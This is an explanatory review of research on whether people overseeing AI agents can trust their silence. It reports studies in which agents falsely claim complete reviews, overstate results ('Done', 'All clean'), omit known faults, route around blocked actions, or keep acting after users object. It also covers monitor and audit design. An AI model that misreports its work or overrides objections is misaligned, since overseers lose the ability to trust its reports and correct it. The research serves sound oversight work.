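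When the checker blocks an action, it may not interrupt the user, because the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An hour without interruptions could mean that every action was safe, that the checker missed a dangerous one, or that it blocked several actions and the agent found another way each time.

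The checker also looks only for actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, so its silence isn't evidence that the code works. Edits to files inside the project skip the checker because the user can review them later.

Anthropic acknowledges that the checker is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow this advice have to stay alert even though the system seldom gives them a reason to. In the laboratory, false alarms led people to keep checking while the system was silent. When an agent handles blocked actions itself, the user doesn't see the checker's false alarms and so misses an occasional reminder that the checker makes mistakes.

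## How often do AI agents fail to report that something went wrong?

A checker like the one in Claude Code looks only for dangerous actions, so users learn about most other problems from the agent's own report. How often that report omits a problem depends heavily on the kind of problem and how researchers test for it. Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary about 5% of the time in one 2026 test, but failed to disclose a gap in its work about 75% of the time in another.

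An agent can leave an overseer uninformed because it didn't notice a fault, noticed it but left it out, or reported something false. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a procedure for finding false reports in agents' transcripts. Graders look for errors that appear in a tool's output but not in the summary, claims of work that never happened, and confident claims about things the agent could not verify. They can do this without deciding whether the agent meant to mislead.

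### Faults planted in an agent's tools

The experiment in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested whether AI agents noticed that something had gone wrong. Six models each worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a travel booking service. The models were grouped into three pairs from the same family, each with one ordinary model and one reasoning model, which generates reasoning before it answers.

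Most trials had one planted fault, which occurred once. Three kinds of fault produced an explicit error: the tool timed out, was missing, or rejected a parameter as if its name had changed. The fourth kind returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing. Of the 1,920 trials, 384 had no planted fault. In another 226, the fault never took effect, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool. Excluding those 226 left 1,694 trials for analysis, including the 384 without a fault.

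A language model then classified whether the agent's next message treated the tool's result as a problem. The model was not told which trials contained a fault. A human coder's classifications matched the model's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both classified.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit error** | 936 | 91.3% | 88–94% |
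| **Plausible wrong value** | 374 | 58.8% | 46–71% |
| **Correct result** | 306 | 26.8% | 18–37% |

Agents noticed between 91.2% and 91.6% of each of the three explicit errors, although each called for a different response. They seem to have reacted mainly to the error message. A wrong value comes with no message, so the agent has to check it against something else it knows, for example that a car's fuel level cannot exceed its tank's capacity. Timing does not explain the gap between explicit errors and wrong values, since timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step.

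Reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families, though the difference was clear in only one of the three families. They changed their next action more often. Some reasoning models may also have noticed a fault without mentioning it, which the experiment counted as not noticing.

Telling the models to check their tool results did not help either. In extra trials with one pair of Claude models, the experimenters added an instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. The models noticed 59.6% of wrong values with the instruction and 60.6% without it. The trials covered only one wording and two models, and the paper cites earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which a short warning did improve detection. The models in that earlier work judged a single output on request, which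 may be easier than spotting a wrong value in the middle of a task.

### What the agent's silence proves

Suppose that 10% of tool results contain a fault, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then gives these odds after the agent has raised no problem:

- explicit errors: (1 ÷ 9) × (0.087 ÷ 0.732) = 0.013, or a chance of about 1.3%
- plausible wrong values: (1 ÷ 9) × (0.412 ÷ 0.732) = 0.063, or a chance of about 5.9%

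Silence therefore rules out most of the risk of an explicit error but less than half the risk of a wrong value. The 5.9% could be anywhere from about 4% to 8%, given the confidence interval for wrong values and holding the false alarm rate fixed. The 10% is an assumption, because the experimenters chose how often faults occurred.

An agent's objection is also weak evidence that a value is wrong. If 100 of 1,000 results had wrong values, agents would object to about 59 of those and 241 of the correct results, so only about one objection in five would be correct.

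An overseer who reads only the agent's final report may learn less than these figures suggest, because the experiment looked at the agent's next message instead. An agent might notice a strange value, work around it and never mention it again. It might also say nothing at first and raise the problem at the end.

Inspecting the finished work may not reveal the fault. In runs with a wrong value, the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, only slightly less often than two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). If the agent only reads the wrong value, the environment may be unaffected, but the agent's answer to the user may still be wrong.

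The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Qwen3, none of which is among the strongest of late 2026. Newer models may detect more wrong values.

### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and examined what they told the user at the end. The models carried out up to five review tasks, such as a security audit, for a total of 1,140 runs. The files were small enough for every model to read in full, and the instructions asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

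Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In those incomplete reviews, they:

- admitted the gap 19.6% of the time
- did not mention it 27.5% of the time
- falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time.

If an agent didn't admit to skipping files, an overseer would have only slightly less reason to think its review was incomplete. The chance would fall from 67.9% before reading the report to 63% after. The second figure assumes that no agent that opened every file wrongly said it had skipped some. On that assumption, 988 runs ended without an admission, and 622 of those reviews were incomplete.

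The models failed in different ways. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete reviews and falsely claimed completeness in 9.8%. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned but falsely claimed completeness in 59% of its incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 would therefore look far more honest than Opus 5 on a test that counted only false claims, and far less honest on one that counted only omissions.

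Each agent's own record showed which files it had opened, so it had the information it needed to report the gap. But an agent could falsely claim to have reviewed every file because it never compared that record with the list of files it was asked to review. The research runs that Fei and colleagues examined are stronger evidence of agents leaving out known problems, because those agents had written the flaw down themselves.

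Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, but they warned their users.

These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, with many files and scattered evidence, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

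*An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what* describes a smaller experiment in which agents reported no problems in any of 160 runs without outside interference, even when an agent had undone its own work.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of reports, which is still the best available rate from everyday work. They drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat* and took one report from each where they could, without first screening for problems. Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 had more than one.

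The sample includes only developers who worked on public projects and agreed to share their logs, so it leaves out company projects and may also leave out sessions that developers abandoned. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of these reports, not as a general rate.

An unfaithful claim also does not always hide a defect. One agent correctly created four new to-do files but reported 14 pending items when there were ten. The share of reports that conceal faulty work is therefore probably lower than 37%.

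Yang and colleagues studied what kinds of false claims agents make, using 339 claims that agents admitted were false after users challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent passed 225 tests but sent its changes to the wrong place, then reported "Done".

Another agent ran a tool that checks code for errors but displayed only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The one remaining line showed that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. The agent could not have seen an error message that its filter had removed, but it still claimed more than the remaining line supported.

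These 339 claims show which false claims users catch. They may not be typical of the ones nobody questions.

### Complaints and press reports

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which a user described an agent handling a task in a way they had not expected. These posts contained 6,623 separate accounts of failure, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misreported its own actions. One user later discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

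The 10.3% is a share of complaints. Calculating a failure rate from it would require knowing how many tasks these users gave to agents, how many false reports they never noticed, and how many they noticed but did not post about. Mittal and colleagues used Reddit only to find as many kinds of failure as possible.

In a survey of how common the 23 kinds of failure were, 73 experienced users each read scenarios about five kinds and said whether they had experienced them. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no relation to the ranking in the survey (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Unprompted recall was also a poor guide to how common failures were. Of the 16 users asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it from an agent, but none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

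The survey cannot give a rate per task either, because it asked only whether each kind of failure had ever happened, and at most 17 people answered about each kind. Respondents could also report only the failures they had noticed. Four of 17 said an agent had appeared to succeed while missing the purpose of the task, for example by skipping the tests it was supposed to make pass. That number may be low because such failures are rare or because users seldom discover them.

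Press reports have similar limits. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched two public collections of AI incidents, which draw largely on news coverage, and selected 695 in which something went wrong between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. In 152 of them (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. For example, an agent made by Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

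This category covers what people noticed, not what the system reported. It includes a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. An outside academic found fabricated references in it after publication, but the people who prepared the report could have checked the references themselves.

These collections include only failures that somebody eventually detected and made public, even the "undetected" ones. They omit failures that nobody found and most of those that organisations dealt with privately. They also omit some recorded cases that the search missed. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 incidents their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that roughly 230 of the 2,775 did.

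Comparisons between groups within the collection are also unreliable. Errors went undetected in 25% of incidents where people were closely involved in the system's work and in 16% of those where it acted more independently. These figures don't establish that independent agents hide fewer errors, because journalists may be more likely to cover an independent agent when it does something conspicuous, such as deleting a database. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences.

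### Has training made reports more honest?

Anthropic tests honest reporting by asking a model to summarise the transcript of a coding session that contains failures a user would probably miss, such as failed tests. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article about Anthropic's system card (a company's published account of a model's abilities and risks), reports that the summaries were dishonest in 65.2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Training for honesty may explain much of the drop, but the models differ in size as well as age.

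The improvement did not carry over to the file reviews. In 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75%), Fable 5 either didn't mention that the review was incomplete or falsely claimed it was complete. A failed test appears in the transcript for the model to report, but an unopened file produces no error message, so the model has to work out what is missing. This resembles the difference between explicit errors and wrong values in the tool experiment, although no study has tested whether it explains Fable 5's results.

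OpenAI has also tried to train its models not to make false reports. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to training that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still failed to disclose the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without this training, so the result doesn't show whether it helped. Unlike the training tasks, the reviews were possible to finish, so a model that had learned to admit that a task was impossible might not admit that it had stopped early.

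Smyth and colleagues suggest two reasons why false claims persist, neither involving an intention to deceive. Training may reward convincing reports over accurate ones when the grader cannot see what the agent did. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. The experiment did not test either explanation.

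More capable models in the same family were no more likely to disclose a gap. Agents opened more files when they had to share the work with subagents, which each take on part of a task. But when their reviews were still incomplete, the six models tested this way failed to disclose the gap 83 to 100% of the time.

Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to lie from the business deploying it. Lying on instruction differs from failing to volunteer a problem, but the finding means that an overseer cannot assume a model update makes an agent's reports more reliable.

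Tests also miss some failures, even when the results are good. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the failures that remained, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence about whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

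## Do people overseeing AI agents intervene too little when nothing is flagged?

Programmers who review a coding agent's work miss many faults that nothing flags. It is less clear that the lack of a flag makes them miss more, because the main studies have no comparison group that would show this.

### Programmers reviewing an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct on two tasks. On two others it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed, and on the remaining two it had an obvious defect, which made the checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before submitting, but were told in the instructions that the checks covered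 only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one (an average of 4.12 against 4.30 in the first round of tasks), so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal which reviews to repeat. Time spent was a better guide, since participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

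Most participants did check the code. The 43 misses happened at different stages:

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

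In one task, the agent's code for adding up members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have exposed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total did not come to zero.

In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested a specific risk. When participants produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. Their main difficulty was therefore knowing what to look for, which a count of their checks would not have revealed. They went beyond the required checks in about 92% of silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw the results of their first three solutions. One participant, who had failed one of the three, suspected "a trap in the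 questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may also explain some of the improvement.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. On the hardest task, only one of 12 participants fixed the defect, but average confidence was still 4.08 out of 5.

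### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the obvious defects, but give no rate. Participants could hardly have missed them, because a comment beside the failed checks pointed to the problem and nobody could hand in the work until the checks passed. The obvious defects were also cruder than the silent ones, and in some the code returned nothing at all. Comparing the two kinds of defect therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a flag.

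Dissanayake and colleagues think a visible failure may also prompt closer scrutiny of later tasks, which fades after a single success. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because only six people were in the second group.

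There are further reasons to interpret the 9% cautiously. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed it 39% of the time. If the extra scrutiny had only worn off, the rate should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling to 9%. The 39% is an imperfect baseline, though, because half of those tasks came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. One more repair would have doubled the 9%, and the published totals are inconsistent by one repair. The overall rate after a visible failure, 40% of 35 tasks, implies 14 repairs, but the two groups add up to 13.

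### Did silence make reviewers less careful?

The experiment can't settle this question because every participant had an agent and every silent defect came with passing checks. Settling it would require a comparison group that reviewed the same code without any checks. That group might also miss a lot, as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did when they had no alert system.

Some faults are hard to find even when people are asked directly whether the work is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company a set of answers from a web-browsing agent, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. Participants saw the agent's usual log of steps for some answers, and for others a redesigned display that also listed the task's requirements, with a green tick beside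 each one the agent had assessed as met.

Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the usual log and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct ones. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted averaged 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the new display. Some of the display's ticks were wrong because they repeated the agent's own mistakes. With so few participants, the rise in confidence is only just distinguishable from chance, but it suggests that a display full of ticks can make people more confident without helping them find errors.

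Whether the programmers checked too little is a separate question, which depends on what a missed defect would cost. Half of the agent's first versions that passed the checks were defective. Suppose a more careful review takes five extra minutes and finds half of the defects. It then pays if a missed defect wastes more than 20 minutes:

5 minutes ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 20 minutes

Most code that people use would meet that test. But the participants did not know how often the agent was wrong, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes". If only 5% of an agent's unflagged work were faulty, the same review would save time on average only if a missed defect wasted more than 200 minutes. The same amount of checking could therefore be too little in the laboratory and about enough at work.

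### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Evidence from everyday use seems more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when it still asked users to approve actions by default. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.

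Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with new users approving each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop paying attention once they trust an agent.

Experienced users interrupt more often, but this doesn't show that they catch a larger share of faults, because Anthropic did not measure the faults that users missed. As an invented example, suppose new users face a problem in 6% of turns and interrupt in 5%. Experienced users take on harder work, so they face a problem in 14% of turns and interrupt in 9%. Even if every interruption dealt with a real problem, experienced users would miss problems in 5% of turns and new users in only 1%. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain some of the rise in interruptions.

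Turning off approvals also changes how people intervene, because they can no longer redirect the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

Users' reasons for interrupting give only limited support to the idea of better-targeted oversight. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users who find an unflagged fault after the agent has finished would normally send a new message, which does not count as an interruption, so the measure leaves out much of the checking that matters most for such faults.

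Intervening less can be the right response to better work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so a task with a fault that both the staff and Claude missed would have counted as a success.

Less reassuringly, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If complex work contains more faults, people are less involved in the tasks where an agent's silence is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. They may still review the results later, in ways Anthropic cannot see.

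Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found a similar pattern in conversations where Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a program. Users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1). These differences are small, and someone who receives a program may test it by running it instead of asking Claude about it.

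Closer monitoring is not always enough to stop an agent. In some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the agent completed a consequential action faster than anyone could react. They also examined 42 incidents in which people closely involved in the work tried to regain control but failed. In 25 of these, the agent carried on after the user objected.

### When developers rely on users' silence

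Developers have a similar problem when they treat a lack of complaints as a sign that their system works. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 62,557 of them as failures. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In another 9%, the user objected to only some of the problems.

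A developer would learn little from the absence of a complaint. By Bayes' rule, if users never complained about successful conversations, silence would lower the chance of a failure only from 63% to 57%. A developer who assumed that every user who did not complain was satisfied would be wrong more often than right.

The 79% figure partly reflects how short many conversations were. In 63% of all the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never responded to an answer. Among longer conversations, users gave no sign of a problem in 50% of failures. Some silent users may also have noticed the bad answer and left. The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", in which the conversation stops without resolving the user's problem. A user who got enough help and closed the window could leave a similar record.

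The labels are uncertain too. GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude's classifications in 94% of cases, but both models used the same list of signals, such as "user corrects AI", which they and a third model had extracted. When they classified the conversations directly, their agreement beyond chance fell from 0.84 to 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement). Sharing a list may have made the labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

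To test whether the problem persists, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which suggests progress, although Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own answers along with the others. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that follows almost automatically from the design, since no user saw the new answers or had a chance to complain about them.

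In the original conversations, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see it fail. Programmers may therefore be more able than most people to notice an AI system's mistakes, and results from coding tools could make oversight look easier than it is in fields such as law or medicine.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

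Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, following a long plan and reading text that the agent produces faster than anyone can review it. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

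The agent does the work that would have kept the person's skills fresh, so they are least prepared when they have to handle a rare failure. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success during training, approvals from tired users will reward work that nobody examined. Systems may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

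The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. People took the shortcuts in the experiments on automation, as did several of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. The claim that overseeing agents erodes skill relies mainly on research into other uses of automation, on users' own accounts and on early studies such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

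Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, so any loss of skill would matter. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who rarely did. This is weak evidence that delegating doesn't reduce skill, because a single session with 36 people could easily miss a gradual decline, and frequent users may have started out more skilled.

Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility. It could arise if a developer treated every conversation without a complaint as a success. In the chat data, doing so would reward the system for 79% of its failures.

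They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they point out, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often while following a long plan. They add that agents may be improving too quickly for people to adjust.

A better reply is that software should handle routine approvals because people are bad at them. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, an automated checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If a checker handles routine approvals, people can concentrate on decisions they do think about, such as whether an agent's plan makes sense. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, along with limits on what an agent may do without approval, but they doubt that better tools alone can prevent fatigue or preserve skill.

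The reply is convincing for permission prompts but less so for finished work, because a checker that looks for dangerous commands will not catch code that mishandles refunds. Automating approvals may even leave people with more code to review. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its checker submit about 25% more code changes than others, though those users may have been more productive to begin with.

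The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can stay good at judging work they did not help produce. Wu gives a modest reason to think they can. For half an hour each week, someone used Wu's agent system as an ordinary user would, with no coding allowed, and these sessions kept finding more silent failures than the automated checks did. But this evidence comes from a single system and from people who set aside time to look for faults, which is different from noticing one while busy with something else.

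### The experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could test whether silence makes overseers less careful by asking overseers to review the same faults with no flagging system, with one that stays silent and with one that works. Radiology has comparisons of this kind, but the evidence on AI agents does not include any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) bases its statement that people overlook unflagged problems on evidence from automated systems that did not use AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared automation bias at the United States Military Academy with that of the general public, could measure only commission errors. Participants in its control group gave only one answer, so they had no chance to correct a mistake without first seeing advice. The paper calls for experiments on omission errors.

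For coding agents, experienced programmers could review changes to a realistic piece of software. Some changes would contain a known fault and others would be sound. Random assignment would make each fault appear equally often in all three conditions:

| Condition | What the reviewer has |
|---|---|
| **No flagging system** | The code and its requirements, and the knowledge that no automatic checks have run |
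| **Silent system** | The same material, with checks that pass despite the fault |
| **Working system** | The same material, with a check that identifies the fault |

If reviewers missed more faults with the silent system than with no system, the silence would have made them less careful. If they missed the same number, the faults were probably hard to find, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment might have missed as many without seeing passing checks. Results with the working system would show how much a correct flag helps.

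The silent system should not raise a false alarm about something else, as the one in the prescribing experiment did. The agent's report should be identical in all three conditions, because a phrase such as "everything works" could reassure reviewers whether or not any checks had run. The software should also record which code reviewers open and which tests they write, to distinguish reviewers who never looked in the right place from those who looked there but did not recognise the fault.

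The experiment would need to be fairly large. If silence raised the miss rate as much as in the prescribing experiment, from about 49% to 78%, roughly 40 reviews of faulty code in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 51% to 61% would take about 380 reviews in each condition, and more if each person did several. At least one version of the experiment would also need many more sound tasks, so that faults are rare, because reviewers who find a fault in half the tasks will soon expect one.

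If reviewers missed more faults with the silent system, that would show that silence affects them, but not that they check too little. To test that, the researchers could pay reviewers for each finished task, deduct a known amount for each missed fault, and tell them how common faults are and how often the system misses them. They could then estimate how much checking would earn reviewers the most and compare it with how much reviewers actually do. If reviewers checked about the right amount without a flagging system but too little with a silent one, silence would be causing them to intervene too little.

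## How can an oversight procedure test whether silence is trustworthy?

An organisation that runs AI agents can measure how far to trust their silence without waiting for such an experiment. It needs several methods, because silence can mean five different things, and a test for a broken alarm won't find a fault that nothing checks for. The alarm takes the least effort to test.

### Is the alarm still working?

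On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose antenna cable. Within an hour of departure, the ship's GPS receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its speed and compass heading without correcting for wind or current.

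The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, displayed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen, and marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. But nobody had programmed the autopilot to read that mark, and nobody had connected the receiver's external alarm. The officers did not notice the letters on the screen during the rest of the 34-hour voyage.

The officers seem to have relied on another alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's estimate by more than 200 metres. It had usually sounded during earlier GPS trouble. This time, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed as the ship drifted off course. The officers also plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. A depth alarm might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding, but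 it was still set to zero, the harbour setting.

A separate receiver on the bridge, which used signals from radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Regularly comparing the two receivers would have exposed the error. A developer whose agent reports a healthy deployment can make a similar comparison by querying the live service for the version it is running.

Alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled at 14:14 on 14 August 2003, the day of the North American blackout. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut down without an alarm in the control room. When a neighbouring company rang about an earlier fault on one of the lines, the operator dismissed the report, which did not match what his own system showed. NERC, the body that oversees the grid's reliability, found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout*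 (2004) that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. The blackout spread to eight states and Ontario and cost $6 billion or more by some estimates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

### "Still working" signals

One remedy is a heartbeat, a signal a system sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. A second program, the watchdog, raises an alarm if the signal stops. The American grid standard *TOP-010-1* now requires a monitor that notifies control room staff when the alarm software fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that the monitor must not fail along with that software. It also suggests checking for readings that have not changed within a set time, since a frozen display can look as if it is showing steady readings.

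A heartbeat takes few resources and limits how long a failure can go unnoticed. With a signal every minute, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of a complete stop within a minute or two. But the signal has to come from the component that overseers rely on. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages when the servers failed, and they restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed that every expected program was running, so the staff thought they had fixed the problem. The alarm software was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

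A better test is to send a harmless artificial fault through the whole system and check that a flag reaches the overseer's screen. This would have exposed the frozen alarm software and the 67 checks in Wu's agent system that ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass. Even this test shows only that the system can report that particular fault.

Ordinary false alarms also help show that a system is still working. The system in the earlier example flags 125 of every 1,000 tasks. If it is working and the tasks are independent, the chance of 30 silent tasks in a row is only about 2%, so a run that long is a reason to suspect a fault. With the higher threshold, it flags 39 in 1,000, and the chance of the same run is about 30%. Overseers therefore have more need of a deliberate heartbeat when a system gives fewer false alarms.

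### Auditing a random sample of unflagged work

A working alarm can still miss faults, and the direct way to find out how many is to check work that it did not flag. Suppose an auditor carefully checks *n* randomly chosen cases and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all unflagged cases is faulty, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

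upper limit on the fault rate = 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 clean cases, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would be clean less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have more than 30 cases and have not yet seen a particular complication.

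Auditors also miss faults. If an auditor finds only half of them, a clean sample limits only the rate of faults the auditor would have found, so the upper limit on the rate of all faults doubles. In general, the limit is 3 ÷ (*n* × the share of faults the auditor finds). Similar limits apply when the audit finds one or two faults.

| Faults found in 300 cases | Upper limit if the auditor finds every fault | Upper limit if the auditor finds half |
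|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| **1** | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| **2** | 2.1% | 4.2% |

The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of the silent defects. Auditors who found the same share of faults would need about 770 clean cases to show that the fault rate was below 1%. The correction also assumes that the auditor has some chance of finding every kind of fault. If the auditor never recognises a certain kind, no number of clean cases can show that it is rare.

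A low fault rate among silent cases does not prove that the system catches most faults. In the earlier example, the system flagged 30 faulty tasks and stayed silent on 875 tasks. A perfect auditor who checked 300 of the silent tasks and found no faults could conclude that fewer than about nine of the 875 were faulty. But if the system missed nine faults and flagged 30, it would still have missed 23% of all faults.

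Audits are also poorly suited to rare disasters. To show that an agent deletes a customer's data in fewer than one task in 10,000, an auditor would have to check 30,000 tasks and find no deletions. It would be easier to take away the agent's permission to delete data.

The upper limit on the fault rate is a poor basis for deciding whether to check a case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can cause problems in later calculations and recommends using other knowledge of the event. After 30 clean cases, the upper limit is about 10%, but two standard ways of estimating the rate without prior knowledge give 3.1% and 1.6%. At a 10% fault rate, a $10 check that finds half the faults pays for itself if catching a fault saves more than $200. At 3.1%, the saving would have to exceed about $640. An overseer who has audited a similar agent can use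 that result to choose between these estimates.

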